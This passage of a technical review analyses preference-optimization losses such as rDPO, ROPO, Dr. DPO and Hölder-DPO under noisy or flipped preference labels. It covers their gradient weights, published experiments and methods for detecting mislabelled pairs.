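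In the single-pair example with 74 percent agreement after flipping, rDPO with c = 0.2 has its optimum at σ(g) = 0.9, the clean value. With c = 0.1, the optimum is only 0.80. Once c reaches 0.26, the share of labels in the minority, no finite optimum exists and the margin grows without bound. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that c is known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. If every pair has only one label, a flexible model can drive the rDPO loss towards minus infinity, because the term in g has no lower bound.

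An influence function taken at ε = 0 is a poor guide to rDPO, because rDPO's correction is only right when ε equals c. Its loss doesn't redescend, but that doesn't make rDPO worse than DPO at resisting random flips.

The correction makes the loss noisier. For a pair with correct margin m, the random flip gives the rDPO loss a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.67|m| at 20 percent flips and 2.4|m| at 40 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs, grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Matching the bound without flips therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data at 20 percent flips and 25 times as much at 40 percent. Symmetric losses have a similar drawback, because random flips multiply their useful gradient by 1 − 2ε.

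### The likelihood of a noisy label

Chowdhury and colleagues also considered a more direct correction but set it aside, objecting that the average of the corrected loss differs from the clean DPO loss. If labels flip at rate ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ + ε(1 − σ), and the corrected loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Its optimum is right as long as the model can represent the clean probabilities. In the single-pair example, the noisy probability 0.2 + 0.6σ equals 0.74 exactly when σ is 0.9.

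Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, revive this loss and give each pair its own flip rate. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the two responses' lengths, their log-probabilities and their implicit rewards, using the average and the absolute difference of each. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. The gradient weight is

w(g) = (1 − 2ε)σ(1 − σ) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ].

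The weight is zero when the predicted flip rate is one half. Above one half it is negative, so the model trains towards the reversed label. No symmetric loss can do this, because none uses information about which pairs are likely to be flipped.

The method's two theorems don't cover its starting point, where both the language model and the flip rates are unknown. The first shows that the language model reaches the clean optimum if the flip rates are right, and the second shows that the flip rates converge if the language model is right. When neither is known, an observed agreement of 74 percent on one pair could mean 90 percent true agreement with 20 percent of labels flipped, or 74 percent with none flipped. Only a pattern across many pairs can distinguish the two explanations.

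Xu and colleagues tested the method on noise with a strong pattern. They scored each pair with a randomly initialised logistic model of the same features and flipped the pairs that scored above a threshold. With 40 percent of pairs flipped in a cleaned-up version of the HH data, their method still ranked 98.8 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 62.0 percent for the best of the other methods. This noise flips some kinds of pair every time, so averaging cannot help and a method that learns the pattern has a large advantage. Noise in real annotations is unlikely to be so regular.

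### ROPO's mixture

*ROPO* adds α parts of the sigmoid loss to one part of the DPO loss and scales the sum so that the largest gradient weight is 1:

w(g) = [4α/(1 + α)²] (1 − σ)(1 + ασ).

With the usual setting of α = 14, the weight peaks at a margin of about −0.14 and falls to 0.59 at −2 and 0.27 at −5. It never drops below 0.25 for negative margins, because the DPO part still contributes there, so the mixture is not redescending. *ROPO* keeps this part deliberately. The sigmoid loss alone pushes every preference to certainty, which could erase minority views, while the DPO part makes the optimum softer. But random flips shift that softer optimum, so the mixture is not symmetric either.

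Between rounds of training, the full method also discards the fifth of the pairs with the highest losses, which reduces their pull to zero. To reuse their prompts, it samples new responses from the model, pairs them with the original responses, which it treats as preferred, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. *ROPO* argues that its loss separates flipped pairs from clean ones better than the DPO loss does. For any one model, however, both losses rank the pairs in the same order, because both fall steadily as the margin rises. Any advantage must come from the margins that training with the mixture produces.

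### Did any earlier loss redescend?

Fujisawa and colleagues say they prove that no existing alignment method redescends. This is true of four of the five losses they examine. It is also true of *ROPO*'s mixture, which they don't examine. But the mixture's sigmoid component does redescend, because its weight, σ(1 − σ), goes to zero as σ does. The noisy-label likelihood also redescends for any fixed flip rate ε between zero and one half, because the numerator of its weight goes to zero while the denominator tends to ε. Both losses were in print in 2024, a year before Hölder-DPO, although neither paper used its loss alone as the main method.

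The fifth loss, Dr. DPO, is a complete method, and the published disproof is mistaken. Wu and colleagues define its loss as

−β′ log E[σ(g)^(1/β′)],

where E averages over the dataset and β′ is a positive constant. The logarithm is an increasing function, so minimising this loss is the same as maximising the average of σ^(1/β′). On the full data, Dr. DPO therefore has the same optimum as an ordinary loss of −σ^(1/β′) per pair, with the gradient weight

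w(g) = (1/β′) σ^(1/β′) (1 − σ).

This weight goes to zero as σ does, for every β′. At β′ = 1 it is exactly the weight of the sigmoid loss, so Dr. DPO is also symmetric at that setting. At β′ = 2, which Wu and colleagues describe as the risk-tolerant setting, the weight redescends slowly and random flips move the optimum. As β′ goes to infinity, Dr. DPO becomes DPO.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed a version of this loss for image classification years earlier, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. Their loss is (1 − σ^q)/q, where σ is the probability of the recorded label. As q approaches 0, it becomes cross-entropy, the counterpart of the DPO loss. At q = 1, it is mean absolute error, which for two labels is the sigmoid loss up to scale. Dr. DPO corresponds to q = 1/β′. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise because mean absolute error can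 train poorly on difficult datasets. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives the correct label a probability of about 1 percent, so mean absolute error gives that label little weight, as it would a wrong one. Preference pairs start at 50 percent, so the problem should be milder for them.

Dr. DPO reduces the weight of flipped pairs by favouring pairs that the model already fits. Its formula uses the reweighting of the data that maximises the model's log-likelihood, subject to a penalty for departing from the actual dataset. Wu and colleagues present this as protection against the worst case, but a worst-case objective would do the reverse, giving the most weight to the pairs that the model fits worst, including flips.

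The table gives each loss's weight as a multiple of its weight at zero margin. For rDPO and the noisy-label likelihood, the last column refers to the clean DPO optimum. Both losses assume the correct flip rate of 20 percent.

| Loss | Weight at g = −2 | at g = −5 | Limit | Clean optimum kept under 20% random flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.76 | 1.99 | 2 | no |
| rDPO | 1.46 | 1.59 | 1.6 | yes |
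| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| *ROPO*, α = 14 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.25 | no |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0 | yes |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0 | no |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 (sigmoid) | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0 | yes |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0 | yes |

The error in the disproof is in a denominator. Differentiating the Dr. DPO loss gives each pair the DPO gradient multiplied by

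σ^(1/β′) / E[σ^(1/β′)],

with the average taken over the whole contaminated dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues write this correctly at the start of their proof. As ε goes to zero, the contaminated dataset becomes the clean one, so the denominator should become the clean average. In their theorem it is instead the average over the flipped pairs alone. If all the flips are copies of one pair, the numerator and denominator are then equal, the factor is 1, and Dr. DPO appears to pull as hard as DPO. Suppose instead that β′ is 1, the clean average of σ is 0.82, and the model gives the flipped label a probability of 0.001. The correct factor is 0.001/0.82, or about 0.0012.

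The disproof describes one real situation, a training batch that contains only flips. In practice, Dr. DPO averages over a batch, so a pair's weight depends on the other pairs in that batch. In a batch of one pair, the factor is always 1 and the method is DPO. In a batch of four pairs with β′ = 1, where three have a margin of 3 and the fourth is a flip with a margin of −5, the flip gets less than 1 percent of its DPO weight. If all four are equally implausible flips, each gets its full DPO weight.

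In a batch of B pairs, the probability that a flipped pair appears only with other flips is ε^(B−1), where ε is the flip rate. As equally implausible flips become more extreme, their average weight therefore falls to that fraction of the DPO weight instead of to zero. For batches of four, the fraction is 0.8 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent and 6.4 percent at 40 percent. Fujisawa and colleagues trained in batches of four and accumulated gradients over eight of them. If their version of Dr. DPO averaged within each batch of four, it had slightly less protection than the full-data formula gives, but still far more than DPO.

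## Do redescending losses protect models in experiments?

Models trained with redescending losses usually do better on noisy preference data than models trained with DPO. Most of the experiments can't show that the redescending property is the reason, because the losses also differ from DPO in how far they let margins grow. The clearest evidence that the property itself helps comes from simulations where the true preferences are known.

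### The tests of Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues began with a task in which software can score every output. They used GPT2-large (774 million parameters) to generate four continuations of the first 20 tokens of each film review. SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier, scored the continuations, and the more positive one in each pair became the winner. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removes near-ties, and used 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. After flipping 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training labels at random, they trained GPT2-large with DPO, conservative DPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO, using ten random seeds.

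Hölder-DPO had the highest average SiEBERT score at every flip rate, and its score fell only slightly as the rate rose. It kept improving after the other methods had stopped early in training. With 40 percent of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO scored 0.942 with the default γ = 2 and 0.956 with γ = 6. The comparisons with other losses all used γ = 2, so its lead doesn't come from picking the best γ afterwards.

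The second task was dialogue, using Golden HH, a curated version of Anthropic's HH data in which GPT-4 wrote the winning responses. GPT-4 also judged each trained model's answers against those responses. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both base models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). With Phi-2, it was the only method to exceed 50 percent, meaning GPT-4 slightly preferred the small model's answers to its own.

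The largest models in the study had 8 and 12 billion parameters. Fujisawa and colleagues trained them on OASST1, a collection of 18,000 messages in 35 languages, with 40 percent of the labels flipped. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The table gives GPT-4 win rates in percent.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
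|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

These win rates have no error bars. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a lead of less than 3 points over Dr. DPO on one model alone could be due to chance. The leads over DPO are larger, at 5.1 and 4.5 points.

Fujisawa and colleagues attribute Hölder-DPO's gains to the redescending property, which they believe Dr. DPO lacks. But Dr. DPO redescends too, as its gradient weight showed, and it achieves half of Hölder-DPO's improvement over DPO on Ministral-8B and about two fifths on NeMo-12B. Something other than whether the loss redescends must therefore explain the gap between the two methods.

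### Why the gains are hard to attribute

The flipped labels in the first two tasks were unusually easy to identify as wrong from the rest of the data. The sentiment data contained no near-ties, and in Golden HH the winners come from GPT-4 while the losers come from much older models. A model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style from the correctly labelled pairs, and every flipped pair then looks implausible. A redescending loss should do best under these conditions. The tests don't cover errors on close comparisons, where Hölder-DPO can do worse than DPO.

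All the flips were also random, and the default Hölder-DPO loss is symmetric. Its success may therefore come as much from errors cancelling on average as from the fading weight.

A further explanation is that random label flips reduce how far DPO shifts the model, which can be corrected without identifying the wrong labels. If the correct label for a pair always favours response A, DPO's optimal margin is log 4 = 1.39 with 20 percent random flips and 0.41 with 40 percent. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses, so at β = 0.1 the model shifts the log-odds by 13.9 in the first case and 4.1 in the second. Lowering β to 0.029 in the second case would restore the shift to 13.9.

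Fujisawa and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method. At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO has no finite optimal margin, so random flips don't limit its margins in the same way, and the model can move further from the reference model. In the sentiment task, a model that moves further towards positive text will usually score higher, whether or not it is better at telling which text is positive. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they used a similar task and plotted reward against distance from the reference model. Comparing the losses at equal distance would show whether Hölder-DPO learns the preferences more accurately or just moves the model further.

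The learning rate raises a similar problem, because Fujisawa and colleagues left it at the software's default for every loss. Hölder-DPO's weight starts lower than DPO's and shrinks much faster as margins grow, so a learning rate that suits one loss may be too high or too low for the other. They report no search for the best rate for each.

### Other losses under random flips

Nishimori and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, two more losses that are symmetric and redescending. The ramp loss has a constant slope around zero and is flat beyond a threshold on either side, so a pair's weight drops abruptly to zero at the threshold. The researchers added random flips to the HH data and trained models with each loss using ten seeds. The win rates, in percent, were as follows.

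| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| *ROPO* | 86.3 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |

The sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 points with no added flips and by about 2.5 points with them. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the lead is probably real, but it is small, and about half of it is present without added flips. The ramp loss did best of all at 20 percent flips but no better than DPO at 40 percent, possibly because a correct pair whose margin falls past the threshold stops contributing to the gradient and can recover only through training on other pairs.

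A loss doesn't need to redescend fully to provide most of this benefit. Implausible pairs still have some influence under *ROPO*'s mixture loss, but with 40 percent of labels flipped, it came within a point of the sigmoid loss. When Nishimori and colleagues repeated the test on UltraFeedback, the mixture loss beat DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 2.9 points with 40 percent flipped.

Some robust methods don't aim to reduce the pull of implausible labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose DPO-PRO, which trains the model against the worst label probabilities within a set range. When the model contradicts a recorded label, the loss is highest if that label is fully trusted, so training against the worst case doesn't weaken the preference pair's pull. The method instead restrains overconfidence on pairs that the model fits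 well.

### Simulations with known preferences

In a simulation the true parameters are known, so we can measure how far each loss's estimates are from them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares ways of handling flipped labels in a simulated log-linear model with 10 or 50 features and 2,000 or 8,000 pairs. Its method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and uses the noisy-label likelihood with a flip rate of 1 − w for that pair. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the model. A penalty on −log w keeps w at exactly 1 for pairs that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly. The penalty levels off at a finite value, so w can fall to 0 for pairs the model strongly contradicts, which reverses their labels.

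Luo and colleagues list Hölder-DPO among related methods but did not run it. Their comparison includes one fixed redescending loss, the noisy-label likelihood with a single flip rate for all pairs, which John Copas proposed for logistic regression in 1988. Trimming goes further and discards the worst-fitting pairs. Clipping uses an adjustable slack, as R³M does. The comparison also covers PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which mixes the loss for the recorded label with losses for a reversed label and a tie, in proportions that depend on the margin.

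The simulations used three kinds of flips. Random flips did not depend on the pair's features. Biased flips were more common where a feature unrelated to the true preference was high, as if it had swayed the annotators. Obvious flips affected only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. The table shows the angle in degrees between the estimated and the true parameters, which determines how many pairs the model misranks. The first two columns average over flip rates from 10 to 40 percent, and the last column averages over rates of 5 and 10 percent.

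| Method | Random flips | Biased flips | Obvious flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with all labels correct | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.6 |
| rDPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.4 |
| Clipping | 21.6 | 33.2 | 6.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 21.6 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| Trimming | 21.9 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 21.4 | 32.7 | 5.3 |
| RW-DPO | 21.7 | 32.4 | 5.3 |

Under random flips, no method ranks pairs noticeably better than DPO. Because the features in this test were symmetric, random flips shrink DPO's parameters without systematically changing their direction. Luo and colleagues also report the relative error, which is the distance from the true parameters divided by their length. DPO does much worse on this measure, with an error of 0.632, compared with 0.385 for the noisy-label likelihood and 0.381 for RW-DPO. Nearly all of this gap comes from the scale of DPO's parameters. If we multiplied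 them by the best constant in each run, the relative error would be the sine of their angle to the true parameters, which averages at most 0.374. Rescaling by one well-chosen number would therefore make DPO as accurate as the best robust method, and lowering β would do the same in a language model.

No loss in the table protects the model from biased flips. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the angle is 15.9 degrees for DPO, 14.3 for the noisy-label likelihood and 13.9 for RW-DPO, compared with 8.8 with correct labels. At 40 percent, it is about 58 degrees for all three. The flipped labels agree with one another, so the model learns the bias, and the flips that follow it are no longer implausible under the model. These results are for skewed features. With symmetric features, the same bias harmed the rankings about as little as random flips did.

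Redescending losses are meant to handle obvious flips, and here the results match the theory well. The flips add 4.1 degrees to DPO's error. The noisy-label likelihood removes about four fifths of this, clipping two fifths, and rDPO, which corrects for random flips, almost none. The difference between clipping and rejecting also grows as the errors become more obvious. When Luo and colleagues raised the minimum true margin of the flipped pairs from 1.5 to 4.5, the error fell from 6.4 to 5.0 degrees under both trimming and RW-DPO. Under clipping it rose from 6.6 to 7.0, because a clipped pair pulls on the model equally hard however wrong its label is.

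These comparisons favour the robust methods because all methods were tuned on a fifth of the data with correct labels, which a real project rarely has. Protection also increases error when no labels are wrong. The relative error was then 0.311 for the noisy-label likelihood and 0.178 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

### Mislabelled pairs in language models

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with up to 30 percent of the labels flipped at random. They gave rDPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate. For 2,000 prompts, a reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of a DPO model trained without added flips. The table gives win rates in percent after two passes through the data, averaged over three seeds.

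| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | not run | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO never reversed a label in these runs. With Luo and colleagues' settings, the reliability of the most strongly contradicted pairs settles at about 0.54. Such a pair keeps at most 8 percent of its DPO weight, so the method behaved much like a redescending loss. Its win rate didn't fall as more labels were flipped, while DPO's fell by more than 15 points.

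Other measurements from the same experiment make it doubtful that the protection is as nearly complete as this result suggests. After one pass through the data, RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent fell from 48.8 percent with no added flips to 31.6 percent with 30 percent flipped. DPO's fell less, from 37.8 to 26.4 percent. RW-DPO was still ahead, but its win rate held steady only after the second pass.

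The models that won most often were worse at recognising the preferred response. With 30 percent of the training labels flipped, and after two passes over the data, RW-DPO ranked 61.2 percent of correctly labelled test pairs in the right order, compared with 65.3 percent for DPO and 66.9 percent for conservative DPO, which had the lowest win rate. If RW-DPO had gained its advantage by ignoring wrong labels, one would expect it to rank these pairs better.

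Luo and colleagues used the final model to recompute how much weight PLC-DPO's loss puts on the reversed label of each pair. That weight fell almost equally on flipped and correct pairs, as if the method had chosen pairs at random. PLC-DPO still matched the win rate of RW-DPO, whose corrections fell about two to three times as heavily on flipped pairs as on correct ones.

A model that moves further from its reference model may win more often with these judges, regardless of how its loss treats wrong labels. Among the other three methods, win rates rise from conservative DPO, which restrains margins, to DPO, which restrains them less, to rDPO, which adds a constant push that makes them larger. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the winsorized DPO study, reports the same pattern on safety data without any added flips. On Llama-3-8B, where conservative DPO did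 worse than DPO, rDPO won 82.1 percent of comparisons, 13 points more than DPO. The order was the same on two of the other three models. Dr. DPO won 82.5 percent on Llama-3-8B, barely more than rDPO, which doesn't redescend.

Cho and colleagues argue that reversing doubtful labels helps more than ignoring them. When no extra labels were flipped, their full method won 59.0 percent of comparisons with DPO, averaged over four sets of test prompts. A version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs won 53.4 percent. If they are right, this limits redescending losses, which can reduce a pair's weight but can't reverse its label. But if the method reverses correct labels as often as flipped ones, the extra gain probably doesn't come from correcting wrong labels.

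### Conflicting results for Dr. DPO

Studies disagree sharply about Dr. DPO, the most widely tested redescending loss. Fujisawa and colleagues found that it beat DPO by 2 to 3 points when 40 percent of the labels were flipped, and Liu and colleagues found gains of 10 to 13 points without flipping any extra labels. Cho and colleagues found no gain. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, Dr. DPO won 50.3 percent of comparisons with DPO models trained on the same data.

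Dr. DPO also held up poorly when Cho and colleagues flipped labels. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B with flip rates of up to 30 percent, then compared each model's answers to 80 questions with those of a DPO model trained without added flips. At 30 percent, Dr. DPO won 33.8 percent of comparisons, ROPO 56.9 percent and PLC-DPO 61.9 percent. With 80 questions and a single training run, each figure has a standard error of at least 5 points, but the gap between Dr. DPO and the other two methods is too large for that to explain.

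The choice of β may explain part of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues, who followed the training recipe of Cho and colleagues, set β to 0.01, a tenth of the value in the Hölder-DPO experiments. Suppose a model has shifted the log-odds of a pair by 20 against its label. At β = 0.1, the margin is −2, and Hölder-DPO gives the pair 18 percent of the weight it had at the start of training. At β = 0.01, the margin is −0.2, and the pair keeps 98 percent of its initial weight. Dr. DPO's weight also barely changes over that range. A short training run at a low β may therefore end before any fixed loss begins to redescend.

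PLC-DPO and RW-DPO avoid this problem by dividing each margin by the typical spread of margins before calculating how far to trust the pair. β then cancels out of that calculation, which may partly explain why they did so much better than the fixed losses under this recipe. These three later studies did not include Hölder-DPO, so they don't show how it performs at a low β or when errors are concentrated on close comparisons.

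## Can the trained model tell which labels are wrong, and how many?

A redescending loss gives almost no weight to any pair whose recorded label has a very low probability under the model, so those pairs might be the mislabelled ones. Fujisawa and colleagues consider this way of finding labelling errors the most novel part of Hölder-DPO, because it needs no clean data. They train a model with the Hölder-DPO loss, use its probabilities to estimate the share of wrong labels, and sort the pairs by σ(g), the probability the model gives to each recorded label. If the dataset has 10,000 pairs and the estimate is 20 percent, they flag the 2,000 pairs with the lowest σ(g).

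Sorting pairs by σ(g) gives the same order as sorting them by margin. A DPO model also has a margin for every pair, so it can rank them too, although Fujisawa and colleagues say that DPO and the other losses they examine can't detect flipped pairs. DPO lacks a theoretical guarantee, and its ranking may be worse if wrong labels have distorted the model more. The estimate of how many labels are wrong is newer than the ranking.

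### The scaling parameter

The estimate comes from a free scale, ξ, that Kanamori and Fujisawa added to the density power loss for ordinary measurements. They fit ξq to the data, where q is a normal probability density, and ξ should match the clean share of the data, 1 − ε.

For a fixed q, the density power score of ξq is

γξ^(1+γ)B − (1 + γ)ξ^γ A,

where A is the average of q^γ over the data and B is ∫q^(1+γ), the average that q^γ would have if the data came from q. The derivative in ξ is γ(1 + γ)ξ^(γ−1)(ξB − A), so the best scale is ξ = A/B. If q is the true distribution, the clean data contribute (1 − ε)B to A and the outliers contribute almost nothing, which gives ξ ≈ 1 − ε.

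This works well for measurements. Kanamori and Fujisawa drew 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, replaced a fifth of them with outliers, and estimated the share of outliers at 19.8 percent. In a regression where the expected share was 30 percent, they estimated 26.5 percent.

For preference data, Fujisawa and colleagues replace q with σ(g). They must then assume tail contamination, meaning that the true model gives flipped pairs almost no probability. This holds only for flips of obvious comparisons.

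### What the estimator computes

The integral B runs over all possible examples, so Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the training pairs, as they do in the loss. The raw estimate of the clean share becomes

mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)).

Every σ is below 1, so σ^(1+γ) is smaller than σ^γ for every pair and the ratio always exceeds 1. Taken literally, this would mean that the share of wrong labels is negative. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the ratio exceeds 1 and multiply it by the mean of σ, which always brings it down to 1 or less. They justify this correction with an ideal case in which the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0, so the mean of σ is exactly the clean share. But the raw ratio, which is the part of the formula that comes from the theory, is 1 in that case whatever the noise rate, so it contributes nothing to the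 estimate.

Subtracting the rescaled estimate from 1 gives

estimated noise share = 1 − mean(σ) × mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)) = Cov(σ, σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)).

The covariance is zero when every pair has the same σ and positive otherwise. The estimator therefore measures how unevenly the model's probabilities are spread, whatever the reason for the spread. (The Hölder-DPO paper prints the final estimate as the minimum of 0 and 1 − ξ, which would never be above zero. It should be the maximum.)

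Suppose no labels are wrong, half the pairs are clear comparisons with σ = 0.9, and the other half are ties with σ = 0.5. With γ = 2, the means of σ, σ² and σ³ are 0.70, 0.53 and 0.427. The estimated clean share is 0.70 × 0.53/0.427 = 0.87, so the noise estimate is 13 percent because ambiguity is counted as error. The table gives this case and four others, all with γ = 2.

| Dataset and model | Wrong labels | Estimate |
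|---|---|---|
| Half clear pairs (σ = 0.9), half ties (σ = 0.5) | 0% | 13% |
| Honest judges who agree 90% of the time on every pair, correct model | 0% | 9% |
| Labels chosen by coin toss, σ = 0.5 for every pair | 50% | 0% |
| Random flips, margins of 1 for correct pairs and −1 for flips | 40% | 21% |
| Random flips, margins of 3 for correct pairs and −3 for flips | 40% | 38% |

The second row has no mistakes, only the ordinary disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The last two rows show that the estimate also depends on how far training has pushed the margins apart. For any fixed set of probabilities, the estimate rises with γ, and in the first row it would be 21 percent at γ = 6.

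Kanamori and Fujisawa already had a version for regression that avoids the first of these problems. It integrates over every value the outcome could take, whereas Hölder-DPO uses only the recorded one. With two possible labels, the denominator becomes the mean of σ^(1+γ) + (1 − σ)^(1+γ). If the model is correct and the labels are uncorrupted, the numerator and denominator are equal on average, so the estimated noise is zero for any mixture of clear and close comparisons. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 0.53/0.49 = 1.08. Kanamori and Fujisawa cap the clean share at 1, so the estimated noise is again zero.

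This version can still miss flips. If judges agree 90 percent of the time and 20 percent of labels then flip at random, it gives an estimate of 17.5 percent if the model has kept the clean probabilities. The estimate is zero if the model has instead fitted the 74 percent agreement in the noisy labels, because the labels then agree at the rate the model predicts.

### Tests with known flips

Fujisawa and colleagues tested detection on the film-review task, where they had flipped some of the labels themselves. The estimated noise share was accurate up to a true rate of 20 percent and then levelled off. The table gives their results at a true rate of 40 percent. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that had actually been flipped. The last column is the share of all flips that the method caught, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

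| γ | Estimated noise share | Precision | Flips caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

At the default γ = 2, nearly all the pairs the method flagged were mislabeled, but it missed almost half of the flipped labels. Removing the flagged pairs would lower the noise rate from 40 to about 24 percent. With γ = 6, the rate would fall to about 10 percent, but 11 percent of the correct pairs would also be discarded. The estimated noise rate is 41 percent at γ = 6, very close to the true 40 percent, but it is 31 percent at γ = 4 and 44 percent at γ = 8, and someone who doesn't know the true rate has no way to choose between them. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that the best γ depends on the unknown noise rate.

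The ranking of suspect pairs is more impressive than the estimate of how many are wrong. With γ = 2, 93 percent of the flagged pairs had flipped labels, compared with the 40 percent expected from random flagging. On Golden HH, both the estimated share of wrong labels and the precision were nearly perfect. However, both datasets suit the method because their flipped labels are unusually easy to identify.

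Even a perfect model would make many mistakes in identifying wrong labels when the two responses are closer in quality. Suppose that 20 percent of labels are flipped at random and we know exactly how often honest judges would choose each response. If they would choose response A 99 percent of the time and the label is B, the chance that the label was flipped is 96 percent. That chance falls to 69 percent if they would choose A 90 percent of the time, and to 27 percent if they would choose A 60 percent of the time. In the last case, a label of B is probably honest.

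Luo and colleagues derive a limit from this for every method that has one label per pair. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin. The error rate is 45 percent at a margin of 0.2 and 0.7 percent at a margin of 5. Reliably finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires every margin to be at least about log n, which is roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs. A second judge's opinion on the same pair would help, but collecting more pairs doesn't, because each new pair brings its own uncertain label.

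Experiments with RW-DPO show how much the difficulty of the comparisons matters. In simulations where only obvious pairs had flipped labels, it caught 95 percent of the flips and flagged 0.8 percent of the correct pairs, for a precision of 91 percent. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on UltraFeedback with random flips, RW-DPO caught only 30 to 31 percent of the flips and flagged 11 to 13 percent of the correct pairs. At most half of the pairs it flagged were flipped. RW-DPO and Hölder-DPO are different methods, but both judge labels by the margins of the model being trained, and UltraFeedback is closer to ordinary preference data than Golden HH is.

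### The estimate for Anthropic's data

Fujisawa and colleagues then trained Phi-2 on Anthropic's HH data without adding label flips. They estimated a noise share of about 25 percent, the highest of the three datasets they examined. They take this to confirm earlier reports that the data are noisy.

But the estimator could return such a figure even if nobody had made a mistake. At γ = 2 the margins keep growing as long as training continues, which pushes σ towards 0 or 1. The estimate then approaches the share of labels that the model contradicts. Honest judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model produce many such labels, perhaps nearly 30 percent on the helpfulness dialogues by the earlier calculation. The upper end of the earlier range of 15 to 25 percent wrong labels in HH comes partly from this estimate, so the lower end now looks better supported.

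The paper prints two of the pairs the method removed. In one, a user going to a party asks how to take cocaine. The preferred response offers to help but gives no real instructions, and the rejected one offers pictures or a video. In the other, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses give advice, and the rejected one is more specific.

Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because they consider the more informative response more helpful. That description seems wrong to me for both pairs, because a judge asked which response does less harm would make the same choice as the annotator.

 

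Both answers are bad, and the labels correctly mark the less harmful one. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found many pairs like this. Reversing the label on the camera pair would train a model to give more specific advice on spying.

σ(g) may be low here because HH mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A model can learn from the helpfulness dialogues that the more informative response usually wins, and then assign a low probability to a harmlessness label that favors the less informative one. Two examples can't show how common this is, but Fujisawa and colleagues report the same pattern from their manual inspection. Among the removed pairs whose prompts call for a refusal, both responses often supply the information. Cho and colleagues point out that a pair can also be uninformative about preferences, and so neither clean nor flipped. Ranking pairs by σ(g) can't separate these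 cases.

### Does cleaning work because the labels were wrong?

Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from HH and trained new models on the rest. GPT-4 win rates rose for every loss they tried, and DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. They attribute this to simpler losses aligning a model more effectively once the noise is gone. Timing may also matter, because filtering removes a bad pair before training, whereas Hölder-DPO gives it full weight at first.

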